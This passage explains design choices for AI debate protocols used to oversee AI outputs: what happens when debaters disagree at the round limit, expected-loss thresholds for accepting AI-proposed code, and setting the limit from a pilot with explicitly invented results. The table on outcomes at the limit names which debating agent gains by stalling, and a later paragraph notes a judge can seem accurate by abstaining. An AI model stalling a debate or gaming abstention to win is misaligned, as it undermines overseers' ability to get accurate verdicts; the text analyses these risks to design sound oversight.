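Abaskohi and colleagues attribute the saving to agents no longer returning to ideas they had rejected. The tests compared memory systems and didn't vary how disputes use up rounds, so they can't show whether the shared budget helped.

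### What happens at the limit

The protocol needs a rule for the outcome if the debaters still disagree at the limit. This rule also affects how they behave before the limit.

| Outcome at the limit | Who may gain from stalling |
|---|---|
| The judge must choose a side | The side that is ahead |
| The side with the burden of proof loses | The other side |
| The result is "undecided" | The side that expects to lose |
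| The debate continues | The side that needs more time |

Forcing a verdict at the round limit guarantees an answer, but it can hide how close the debate was. In one version of Nguyen and colleagues' legal debates, three agents try to reach unanimity, and if they haven't by the limit, a majority of more than 66% decides. The questions are yes-or-no, so at least two of the three agents always agree and the vote always produces a verdict. A two-to-one split then counts the same as a unanimous answer unless the program records the vote count.

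Asking the judge for a probability preserves that information, though people tend to be overconfident. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time.

A default against one side makes sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose an AI proposes some code, and running bad code does ten times as much harm as rejecting good code. If the judge thinks the code is good with probability $p$, accepting it has an expected harm of $10(1-p)$ and rejecting it has an expected harm of $p$. Accepting is better only if $p$ is above 10/11, or about 91%. A judge who is 80% sure the code is good when the debate reaches its limit should therefore reject it.

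A verdict of "undecided" is useful if someone else can then make the decision. In the same example, suppose a human review carries a loss of 0.5 and always finds the right answer. Review is then the best choice whenever $p$ is between 50% and 95%, since accepting and rejecting would each have an expected loss above 0.5. Without a reviewer, "undecided" usually has the same effect as rejecting the code. Glazer and Rubinstein's example with three verdicts also suggests that the judge should commit in advance to when it will abstain.

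Researchers who allow undecided results should report how many there were. Otherwise, a judge can seem accurate by abstaining on every hard question. *When Order Matters* avoids this by counting a debate without a majority as wrong, although 99.9% of its debates reached a majority.

Extending a debate is most useful when a specific reply is missing. Nguyen and colleagues' voting protocol allows one extra round after a tie, followed by a tie-breaking vote, so the debate can't continue indefinitely. If the agents are stuck because the question is too hard for them, more rounds probably won't help. Morandi suggests sending debates that end without consensus to a stronger model or a person, or adding more agents.

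### Setting the limit from a pilot

A designer can choose the limit by running a small set of longer debates on questions with known answers. *When Order Matters* uses four rounds because agreement and accuracy had mostly levelled off by the fourth round in a pilot. Wang and colleagues cut their 14-round debates short at different points and found that accuracy was close to its peak from round 2 to round 5.

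The result may not hold for another model. With GPT-4.1, stopping after round 3 instead of round 14 lowered accuracy on arithmetic problems from 96.0% to 91.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna was slightly more accurate on the same problems when it stopped early.

For a judged debate, the procedure is:

1. Run every debate to a generous limit, such as five rounds, without telling the debaters when it will end.
2. Log the judge's verdict after each round, and count the corrected and spoiled ones.
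3. Divide the cost of the round by the net number of verdicts gained.
4. Keep adding rounds while the price of an extra correct verdict is below what it is worth.

Here are invented results for 200 debates. Each extra round costs $0.10 per debate, or $20 for all 200, and each correct verdict is worth $5.

| Round | Corrected | Spoiled | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | Cost per extra correct verdict |
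|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 124 | 62% | – |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 144 | 72% | $1.00 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 152 | 76% | $2.50 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 154 | 77% | $10.00 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 152 | 76% | No gain |

Accuracy is highest after round 4, but each extra correct verdict from that round costs $10, twice what it is worth, so the designer should stop after round 3. A later round can sometimes recover the loss. If that might happen, the designer should compare the combined gain from both rounds with their combined cost. Here, rounds 4 and 5 together gain nothing.

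However, the pilot is too small to be sure that round 3 helps. Round 3 had a net gain of 8 verdicts, with a 95% margin of error of about 9.5. Only the gain from round 2 is clearly above zero. The designer would need about 580 debates to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement like the one in round 3.

If the judge changes 12 of its 200 verdicts when it rereads the round 3 transcripts, most of the 16 changes in round 4 could be noise.

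Wang and colleagues' results show how much such figures can vary. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 43.3% in separate three-round debates and 48.7% in longer debates that the researchers cut off after three rounds.

You can test an adaptive rule on the same log without running new debates. Suppose the program stops after round 2 if the verdict hasn't changed since round 1, and otherwise continues to round 3. In the invented pilot, 160 verdicts didn't change in round 2, and 114 of these were right. The other 40 debates continue to round 3, and say 31 of them end with the right verdict. The rule then gives 145 correct verdicts in an average of 2.2 rounds.

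Compared with running three rounds in every debate, this rule saves $16 but produces seven fewer correct verdicts, worth $35. It stopped 46 debates in which the judge had been wrong twice in a row, and a third round would have corrected some of those verdicts.

Before adopting any limit, the designer should test it on new questions, with debaters who work under the rule that will apply in practice.
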